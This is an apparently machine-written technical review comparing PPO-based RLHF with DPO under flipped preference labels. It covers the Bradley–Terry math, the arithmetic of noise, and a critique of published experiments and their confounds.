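# Comparing PPO-Based RLHF and DPO under Label Noise: Separating the Reward Model from Sampling, Compute and Tuning

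## The two training pipelines and what a wrong label does to each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to people's preferences after the model has learned to predict text. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training on their choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they favoured. The older method trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

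PPO-based RLHF and DPO both learn from annotators' choices, some of which are wrong. Several studies report that models trained with a reward model and PPO lose less quality than DPO models when labels are wrong. The reward model may be the reason, but the methods also differ in sampling, compute and tuning, and any of these differences could produce the same result. Judging whether the reward model is responsible requires knowing what each method computes and where a wrong label enters the computation.

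### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label marking one response as better. The marked response is usually written $y_w$ (winner) and the other $y_l$ (loser). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established the PPO pipeline for general instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking produced up to 36 pairs.

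To get from choices to scores, both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the difference is zero, annotators are equally likely to choose either response, and when it is 2.20, nine in ten choose the first.

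An explicit reward model $r_\phi$ is a network fitted to this assumption. It is usually a copy of the language model with the output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

### What PPO optimises

In the second stage the language model becomes a "policy" $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

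$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of this stage. This distance is the policy's KL budget, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so without the penalty the policy will learn to produce high-scoring text that nobody would like.

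PPO works towards this maximum in a loop. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a value model estimates what score to expect. The update then raises the probability of responses that scored above the estimate and lowers the probability of those that scored below it, with a limit on the size of each step. The loop uses no annotator labels, so a wrong label can reach the policy only through the reward model's scores.

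### The DPO loss is the reward-model loss

DPO starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is no use for finding the policy. It can, however, be solved for the reward:

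$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$ in the reward-model loss gives

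$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the same logistic regression with a different function inside it. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form, so the substitution loses no generality in principle. The two functions differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The basic version of the method is called "offline DPO" because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples no new responses.

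The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which grows as the model's own ranking departs from the label. Suppose the model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2.20. The weight is 0.10 if the label is right and 0.90 if it is wrong, so mislabelling the pair makes its weight nine times as large. The reward model's gradient weights pairs in the same way, because its loss has the same logistic form.

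### The arithmetic of flipped labels

The standard model of label noise, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt along with most of the literature, swaps winner and loser in each pair independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, somewhere between 0 and ½. If annotators truly prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, the data can record that preference in two ways: a true preference for $y_1$ that survived, or a true preference for $y_2$ that flipped. The recorded probability is therefore

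$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ this gives $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66$. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.66 (that the probability and the log-odds both come to 0.66 is a coincidence). The same flip rate does not shrink all preferences alike:

| True preference $p$ | Recorded preference $q$ at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds | Share kept |
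|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 18% |

Flips distort clear preferences most, because the log-odds of the recorded labels cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 0.85 here. They don't change which response is preferred, since $q$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets correct ranking, not accurate probabilities, as the target of reward modelling, and by that standard uniform flips would do no harm given unlimited data. But they do affect the KL-penalised objective, which also uses the size of the rewards. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, clean labels multiply the odds of the better response over the worse by 9, relative to the reference model, while labels with 30% flips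 multiply them by 1.9. In this respect noise acts much like a higher $\beta$, keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

All of this applies equally to both pipelines. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the implicit reward difference minimising the DPO loss on noisy data is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, the shrunken log-odds. An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, so it learns the same differences. Maximising the KL-penalised objective exactly with that reward model then gives the same policy as DPO.

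Bradley–Terry requires log-odds to add up along a chain of comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this condition to test whether any reward function can reproduce a set of preferences. Flipped labels can break the condition even when the original preferences satisfy it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, which under Bradley–Terry implies 0.988 for A over C. After 30% of labels are flipped, the two steps have log-odds of 0.663 each, or 1.33 in total, while the direct comparison of A with C has only 0.82. No reward function fits all three, so training can only find the closest fit. Both pipelines use the same loss, so the closest fit is the same for both.

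*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the best DPO policy is among the policies available, and optimisation is exact. The theorem does not require correct labels, so it holds even when many of them are flipped. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same equality for unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, and works out when it fails. A difference in robustness must therefore come from having a finite number of pairs, networks that cannot represent the same functions, the choice of responses to train on, or optimisation that stops short of the optimum.

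With finite data, flipped labels reduce the effective size of the dataset. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the recorded preference probability is only $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as far from 50% as the true one, so at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ only 40% of the signal is left. Detecting a signal 0.4 times as strong takes roughly $1/0.4^2$, or about six, times as many pairs. The bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for rDPO, a version of DPO with a noise-corrected loss, has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$. Two methods that differ in data efficiency could therefore perform equally well on a large clean dataset but perform differently once noise has cut its effective size to about a sixth.

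### Noise that was there before the experiment

In most experiments, the labels at "0% noise" still contain errors. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) states that its 0% condition is the original dataset with no deliberate flips added. Existing errors compound with added ones. If 20% of the original labels were already random flips, adding 30% more would bring the total to 38%, and a true preference of 0.9 would appear in the data as 0.60, instead of the 0.66 expected from the added flips alone.

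It is hard to measure how many errors the popular datasets contain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector over five of them. It flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which a language model annotated, 39% in Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP. The 39% cannot be a rate of random flips, because even a perfect judge would then agree with only about 61% of the labels. The best method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, a distributionally robust variant of DPO, agreed with 66% of the test labels in Anthropic's dataset. Either the detector counts close calls as errors or the errors follow patterns that a model can learn, and probably both.

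The second possibility affects how far results from artificial flips apply to real noise. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise depends on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts attracting more disagreement. Uniform flips leave every preference correct on average. But if annotators make an error more than half the time on some type of pair, such as by rewarding a confident but false answer, the recorded preference is reversed, and more data of the same kind reinforces the error.

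A minority label can reflect a real difference in preference rather than an error. At $p = 0.9$, one label in ten goes against the majority even when no labels are flipped. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements include both mistakes and differences of taste.

### Degradation and the robustness gap

Let $S_m(\varepsilon)$ be the score of method $m$ after training at flip rate $\varepsilon$. The score should come from a gold judge, a scorer that the experimenter treats as the truth and never trains on flipped labels. If the test labels are themselves noisy, they compress every accuracy towards 50% and hide part of the damage. The degradation of a method is what it loses:

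$$D_m(\varepsilon) = S_m(0) - S_m(\varepsilon)$$

and the robustness gap is the difference between two such losses:

$$G(\varepsilon) = D_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\varepsilon) - D_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\varepsilon)$$

A positive gap means that the PPO pipeline loses less. Measuring the gap requires a clean and a noisy score for each method, and many papers supply only some of these four numbers. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that win rates fell by 8.7% for DPO at a flip rate of 20%, and by 2.9% to 5.4% for three modified methods. The robustness gap can't be calculated from these degradations without a comparable PPO run.

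A higher score on clean labels is also different from robustness to noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise lowers DPO's score from 60 to 52 and PPO's from 66 to 57. PPO scores higher on both clean and noisy labels, but it loses nine points while DPO loses eight, so the robustness gap is minus one. Comparing only the noisy scores would wrongly suggest that PPO is more robust.

The confusion is easy to fall into because most published comparisons add no noise. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models both ways on five datasets and found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average, which is a difference in $S(0)$. PPO's lead was 1.2 points on UltraFeedback but 0.1 on HH-RLHF, where the error detector flagged far more labels. This is the opposite of what one might expect if PPO were more robust to label noise. The datasets differ in too many ways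 for the result to count as evidence against PPO's robustness, but it isn't evidence for it either.

How much a method degrades also depends on how well it does with clean labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels are pure noise, so the ideal policy for either method is the reference model it started from. Each method has then lost everything it gained from clean labels, and the one that gained more must show the larger degradation. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found a similar pattern across datasets. Accuracy fell more sharply on HH_Golden than on UltraFeedback, and HH_Golden had the higher clean accuracy and clearer differences in quality between responses. A positive robustness gap is therefore more impressive if PPO also had the higher clean score than if it had gained little from clean labels.

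### Six differences between the pipelines

A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the observed effect on its own. An experimenter who flips 30% of the labels, trains one model with each pipeline and finds a positive robustness gap has varied at least six things at once:

| | PPO pipeline | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | A single score from a separate network | A log-ratio of the policy's own probabilities |
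| Source of responses | Fresh samples from the current policy | The fixed responses in the preference pairs |
| Optimiser | PPO, with a value model | Gradient descent on a classification loss |
| Compute | Reward-model training, generation and scoring | Passes over the existing pairs |
| Prompts | Can include prompts without labels | Only prompts with labelled pairs |
| Tuning | Many interacting settings | Few settings, often left at their defaults |

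When people credit the reward model, they mean only the form of the reward. The most plausible rival explanation is the source of the responses. Offline DPO raises the probability of the response that a wrong label marks as the winner. In the PPO pipeline, the policy trains on its own output (on-policy sampling), which is scored by a network trained on many labels. This could well reduce the effect of individual errors. But the DPO loss can also be applied to fresh samples labeled by a reward model or another judge (online DPO), so this advantage need not be unique to PPO.

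The PPO pipeline tends to use both more compute and more prompts than DPO. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory and has to generate text throughout training. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for PPO. PPO also had additional unlabelled prompts in the original DPO paper's summarisation test. Ivison and colleagues removed the difference in prompts by giving both methods the same labelled pairs and drawing PPO's prompts from the same dataset, though PPO still trained on extra generated responses.

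Tuning can favour either method. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that matter for reproducing the PPO pipeline, including switching off dropout, a routine source of randomness in training that makes the KL penalty unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$, yet found that its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, improved PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model, and found it ahead of DPO in every test they ran. Neither study added label flips. If the set-up can change which method wins without added noise, it could also explain a robustness gap of a few points.

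Some of these factors are easy to hold fixed. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both online and offline runs, started from the same checkpoint, kept the hyperparameters identical, and put considerable effort into tuning the offline baseline. Noise adds a difficulty that was absent from their clean-label design. Flips shrink the reward differences, and the ideal policy depends on reward divided by $\beta$, so a $\beta$ chosen on clean labels may be a poor choice at a flip rate of 30%, and may be worse for one method than for the other.

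## What published comparisons under flipped labels measured and found

The most striking evidence that PPO withstands wrong labels better than DPO comes from Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. They randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels in Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data, then trained the open model Llama2-7B with each method on 12,066 pairs. DPO's score fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while the score listed for PPO stayed above 86%.

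| Flip rate | DPO, "reward accuracy" (%) | PPO, "reward accuracy" (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.53 ± 0.81 | 96.64 ± 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 82.62 ± 0.40 | 92.71 ± 1.30 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 68.50 ± 2.52 | 90.21 ± 4.05 | 21.7 |
| 40% | 53.15 ± 2.60 | 86.29 ± 0.77 | 33.1 |

A difference of 33 points is too large to be due to chance. The test set has 654 pairs, so the sampling error of a single score is about two points or less. The standard deviations are uncertain, since Kong and colleagues report DPO's at 40% flips as 2.60 in one table and 0.98 in another, but both values are small compared with the difference.

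The results include no scores for unflipped labels, so how far either method fell from that baseline is unknown. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%, DPO lost 39.4 points and PPO lost 10.4. The PPO figures come from only one model and one dataset. DPO fell similarly with Microsoft's smaller phi-2 model, from 93.19% to 54.98%, but that experiment did not include PPO.

### What the PPO score counts

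Kong and colleagues use the name "reward accuracy" for two measures. For PPO, they define it as the "winning rate of the reward model score" for the preferred responses in the test set. Computing it means training the reward model on flipped labels, scoring both responses in each test pair, and counting how often the better response gets the higher score. Kong and colleagues describe running PPO after fitting the reward model, but every number in the PPO column would be the same without that stage, because the measure doesn't use the language model that PPO trains.

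Kong and colleagues define the DPO score as the "winning rate of policy generations against the selected preferences", but it is probably also an accuracy on test pairs, with each pair ranked by the implicit reward. Their definition sounds as if a judge compared the DPO model's own responses with the chosen ones in the test set, but they name no judge. It would also be surprising if a seven-billion-parameter model trained with 10% flips beat the chosen responses 93% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues, whom they cite for the measure, used both kinds of score in their own dialogue experiment.

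On either reading, nobody scored the PPO policy. If the DPO column records the quality of generated text, the two columns measure different things and the differences between them mean very little. If it records ranking accuracy, both columns measure how well a reward function ranks pairs, and the experiment tests the reward model more than it tests PPO. In that case, the explicit reward ranked 86% of the test pairs correctly at 40% flips, and the implicit reward ranked 53% correctly. Both functions learned from the same pairs with the same logistic loss. On-policy sampling, the value model and any extra prompts cannot have influenced the result, because they belong to the PPO stage, which was not scored.

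That is a large gap between two methods that should learn the same reward differences from unlimited data. Plain DPO probably fitted many of the individual wrong labels. A lack of information in the labels does not explain the gap, because DPO with a noise-corrected loss reached 90% on the same data, even though 12,066 pairs at a 40% flip rate carry roughly as much information as 480 clean ones.

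The logistic loss doesn't seem to be the main cause of DPO's decline either. Kong and colleagues also tested IPO and SLiC, two offline methods that keep the implicit reward but replace the logistic loss with a squared-error loss and a hinge loss. IPO fell from 98.07% at 10% flips to 61.64% at 40%, and SLiC from 96.70% to 58.59%. At 40%, both were a little above DPO and far below the explicit reward model. The cause could be the implicit reward that all three share or the training settings, since Kong and colleagues used one learning rate for every method.

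Explicit reward models are not always so resilient to flipped labels. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B on several datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. With Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 83.85% with the original labels to 69.41% with 20% flipped and 60.60% with 40%. With HH-RLHF, accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs fell from 68.05% to 59.99%. Kong and colleagues used different models and tests, so the losses are not directly comparable in size.

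An accurate reward model also does not guarantee a good policy. Test pairs contain responses written or sampled before training began, while PPO searches for whatever responses the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too highly. A reward model can therefore rank 86% of the test pairs correctly and still lead the policy towards poor text. Detecting this requires scoring the policy's own output.

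### Scores for the policies themselves

Chowdhury and colleagues did this in a film-review experiment, and their results suggest the opposite. The task was to continue the first 20 tokens of an IMDb review so that the whole review was positive. Their gold judge was an existing sentiment classifier, which scores a review from 0 to 1.

They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an older and fairly small language model, on IMDb reviews. The model then wrote four continuations of each opening, which gave six pairs, and the classifier, serving as the gold judge, picked the winner of each pair. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, trained on 10,000 of the rest and kept 2,000 for evaluation. Because the gold judge supplied the original labels, the condition with 0% of labels flipped has no errors by that judge's standard, which is rarely true of experiments on human preference data.

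Next, 40% of the labels were flipped. DPO trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step. The PPO pipeline's reward model trained for the same number of steps at the same batch size, and PPO then made one pass over the training prompts. On clean labels, both policies averaged 0.99. On flipped labels, DPO finished at 0.88 ± 0.32 and PPO at 0.78 ± 0.41. DPO's degradation was therefore 0.11 and PPO's was 0.21, which gives a robustness gap of −0.10 and makes PPO the less robust method by this measure.

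The standard deviations are large because they describe the spread between individual reviews, and the classifier evidently gives nearly every review a score close to 0 or 1. If all scores were exactly 0 or 1, an average of $m$ would imply a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which gives the reported values of 0.41 for PPO and 0.32 for DPO. So about 78% of the PPO model's reviews were positive, compared with 88% of the DPO model's.

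With a few hundred reviews per model, a difference of ten percentage points would be unlikely to come from the sampling of reviews alone. However, the standard deviations don't measure how much either average would change if the training were repeated with a different random seed.

DPO's scores during training suggest that it could move a good deal. Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated the DPO policy every 200 steps but give only a final score for PPO. Setting each DPO score against that single PPO result gives:

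| DPO training steps | DPO score at 40% flips | DPO degradation | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.06 | −0.15 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.27 | +0.06 |
| 600 | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

If DPO training had stopped at step 400, PPO would have looked more robust. If it had stopped at step 200, DPO's advantage would have been 1.5 times what it was at the end. On clean labels, DPO scored 0.99 at all five points, so the stopping time affected the comparison only when the labels were noisy.

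Repeated exposure to the same wrong labels is unlikely to explain the dip at step 400. By then, DPO had processed 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs, so on the usual schedule it had not yet seen any pair twice. The later recovery also looks more like unstable training than steady overfitting, but it is hard to say more with scores only every 200 steps.

A PPO policy may also score higher earlier in training than at the end. Zhang and colleagues tracked PPO policies as they trained against two three-billion-parameter reward models, one fitted to clean labels and the other to labels with 30% flipped. They used a larger reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold judge. With the clean reward model, the gold score kept improving. With the noisy one, it declined late in training, and the policy moved further from its starting model than the clean-label policy did. In a separate comparison of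 responses to helpfulness prompts, the clean-label policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the noisy-label policy 48.7%.

If PPO followed a similar course in the IMDb experiment, its score of 0.78 may have been measured after the peak. A fair comparison would need both methods' scores throughout training, and a rule for choosing when to stop that does not rely on clean labels, which are unavailable in practice.

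Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO policies on flipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, with ties counting as half a win, DPO's win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. These losses of 2.5 and 1.5 points are not directly comparable with PPO's loss of 25.6 points, because the flip rates differ and the treatment of ties may differ too. Their main results compare DPO with its noise-resistant variants, and PPO policies with other PPO policies, so they do not measure the difference in robustness between PPO and DPO.

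The IMDb result also has weaknesses as evidence about modern systems. Positive sentiment is a simple goal, and clean-label scores of 0.99 are too close to the maximum to show whether one method learned more than the other. The pairs also came from the same fine-tuned model that DPO started from, which makes the task easier for offline training than a dataset of other models' responses would. Still, Chowdhury and colleagues did measure the robustness gap, using the same judge for both policies, and found it was negative.

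### An explicit reward model without PPO

In the more recent *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to a head-to-head comparison on current models, although they never used their reward models to train a policy. They fitted explicit reward models and DPO policies to the same two datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. The datasets were TL;DR, in which a model summarises Reddit posts, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, first fine-tuning each on the preferred responses.

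The DPO evaluation compared the trained policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The reward model evaluation used best-of-n sampling. The starting model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest was compared with the starting model's default output. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged both comparisons, and both sets of scores are win rates over the same starting model.

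Wang and colleagues were interested in improved losses, and they present the two kinds of model in separate tables. Putting the uncorrected versions side by side gives a robustness gap for each combination of model and dataset, with best-of-20 sampling in place of the PPO policy:

| Model and dataset | Reward model, win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% flips | DPO, win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% flips | Gap at 20% | Gap at 40% |
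|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | +3.3 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | +4.6 | +5.8 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | +3.4 | +1.4 |

The reward model lost less than DPO in three of the four cases and more in the fourth. The average gap is about 2.6 points at either flip rate, far smaller than the 33-point difference in accuracy that Kong and colleagues found. These estimates are also noisy. Each gap combines four win rates, each based on 1,000 prompts, so sampling error alone would give the gap a standard error of almost three points. Variation between training runs would add to that.

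The two TL;DR results are the more persuasive evidence for the reward model. On TL;DR, the reward model had the higher clean score with both language models, so it had more to lose, but it still lost less than DPO. For Llama on HH, DPO started 5.4 points ahead and the two finished level, so DPO's larger drop partly reflects its larger initial gain.

The results for Qwen on HH are a reason not to generalize these findings to all reward models. With 40% of labels flipped, the reward model's pick from 20 candidates lost to the default output more often than it won. DPO, trained on the same data, still won 58.2% of the time.

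Best-of-20 sampling removes several differences between the two pipelines, because it uses no reinforcement learning or value model and the policy doesn't gradually drift into text that the reward model has never seen. It also adds a difference, since the reward model chooses from 20 responses while DPO generates only one, using a fraction of the compute.

The best-of-20 comparison also does not show how a PPO policy would perform with the same reward models. Choosing the best of $n$ responses moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 2.0 for $n = 20$. PPO can move it much further, and the late decline that Zhang and colleagues observed suggests that a noisy reward model does more harm the longer a policy optimises against it. The best-of-20 scores could easily overstate how well the PPO pipeline would perform.

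### Why one flip rate is not enough

The size of the gap also depends on the flip rate. The most detailed curve covers only DPO and comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using flip rates up to 50%.

Like Chowdhury and colleagues, they built the dataset around a gold judge. The starting model generated eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the true preferences, which they corrupted to the desired degree, and they used the same reward model to judge the finished policy against the starting model. They repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds, more than most studies in this literature.

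DPO's win rate fell faster at higher flip rates. Below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still beat its starting model more than half the time. At 50% it won less than half the time, so training on pure noise made the model worse, presumably because it fitted accidental patterns in the labels.

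The steepening makes sense in terms of effective dataset size, which is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves 16% of the original information, flipping 40% leaves 4%, and flipping 45% leaves 1%. The second fourfold drop takes only half as much added noise as the first. Model quality often falls by roughly the same amount each time the effective data shrinks by the same factor. If that holds here, each extra point of noise does more damage than the last. This argument isn't specific to DPO, so a PPO pipeline would probably have a curve of the same general shape.

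A curve of this kind can turn a small difference between methods into a large gap. Suppose PPO's curve had the same shape as DPO's but was shifted three points to the right, so that PPO at 23% flips did as well as DPO at 20%. With the slopes that Gao and colleagues found, the robustness gap would be under three points at flip rates around 20%, and perhaps six to nine points above 40%. Two teams could compare the same methods at different flip rates and disagree about whether the gap matters.

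The flip rate can greatly affect the gap, at least for ranking accuracy. In Kong and colleagues' results, the difference between the two columns is eight times as large at 40% flips as at 10%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, the average gap hardly changed between 20% and 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues injected noise in the IMDb experiment only at 40%, well inside the steep region, where small differences in training are likely to have their largest effects. The negative gap they found is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 10% or 20%.

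Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in the data are already mislabeled, which makes the choice harder still. If 20% of labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 32%, so an experiment that appears to be on the flat part of the curve may already be close to the steep part.

Gao and colleagues also tried two standard ways to keep a model from fitting noise. A larger β generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did significant harm. The result for β makes sense because uniform flips already shrink the reward differences that DPO learns, and raising β further restrains a policy that was already moving too little in the right direction.

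PPO's KL penalty may explain a positive robustness gap, if it protects the policy by keeping it close to the starting model. The failure of stronger regularisation in DPO counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because PPO applies its penalty to freshly sampled responses, while β in DPO acts only through the fixed pairs. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to PPO because both methods optimise the same objective, but they left the test to future work.

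### Random flips and other kinds of error

The comparisons between explicit reward models and DPO described so far all used uniform flips. Gao and colleagues tested two other kinds of noise on DPO. In the "stochastic" version, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/\gamma)$, where $\Delta r$ is its lead in gold reward and a larger $\gamma$ means more errors. Labels therefore flip more often on close pairs than on clear ones. In the "Gaussian" version, they added a random error to each response's gold reward before the comparison, which imitates an imperfect reward model acting as the annotator.

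At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same damage, which is convenient because uniform flips are the easiest to produce. But in all three, the correct label remains more likely than the wrong one for every pair, so none of them imitates a bias that annotators share. Such a bias could affect the two pipelines quite differently, because a reward model that has learned a systematic mistake will apply it to every response the policy samples.

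Whether filtering the data helped depended on the kind of noise. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs with close gold rewards, keeping only those on which the gold reward model was at least about 80% confident. This removed more than half the data but consistently improved DPO under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because the discarded pairs contained most of the errors. It did not help under uniform flips, where clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. The filter used the gold rewards themselves, so a practical version would work less well. Even so, filtering the data for only one of the two pipelines could produce a robustness gap under one kind of noise and none under another.

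*When Human Preferences Flip* also made the chance of a flip depend on the individual pair. DPO and SimPO, a related offline method that needs no reference model, lost accuracy fastest among the methods tested. The result shows that DPO is fragile under this kind of noise, but not whether PPO is less fragile, because the study tested only offline methods.

In a widely quoted comparison, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to subvert DPO, while PPO required 4%. The comparison concerns deliberate poisoning, where an attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt and how, so it has little bearing on accidental errors.

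## How much on-policy sampling contributes

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO trains on responses sampled from the current policy. This difference would remain even if both methods used the same reward model, so it could by itself produce a gap in robustness to label noise. Online DPO lets researchers study the effect of sampling without switching to PPO. Several groups have used it this way, nearly always with clean labels.

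### What sampling does to a wrong label

Suppose a label marks the worse response in a pair, $y^-$, as the winner over the better response, $y^+$. Offline DPO then pushes the policy towards $y^-$ and away from $y^+$ whenever the pair comes up. Let $m$ be the margin by which the implicit reward already ranks $y^+$ above $y^-$. A correct label would push towards $y^+$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and the wrong one pushes towards $y^-$ with weight $\sigma(m)$. These weights always add up to one, so the margin cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other:

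$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big]$$

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) states a version of this result as a lemma for log-linear policies, in which the log-odds between two responses are a linear function of the parameters. The right-hand side is then constant, so swapping a label distorts the gradient as much at the end of training as at the start. In a neural network, the right-hand side changes during training but doesn't necessarily shrink as the policy gets better at ranking the pair.

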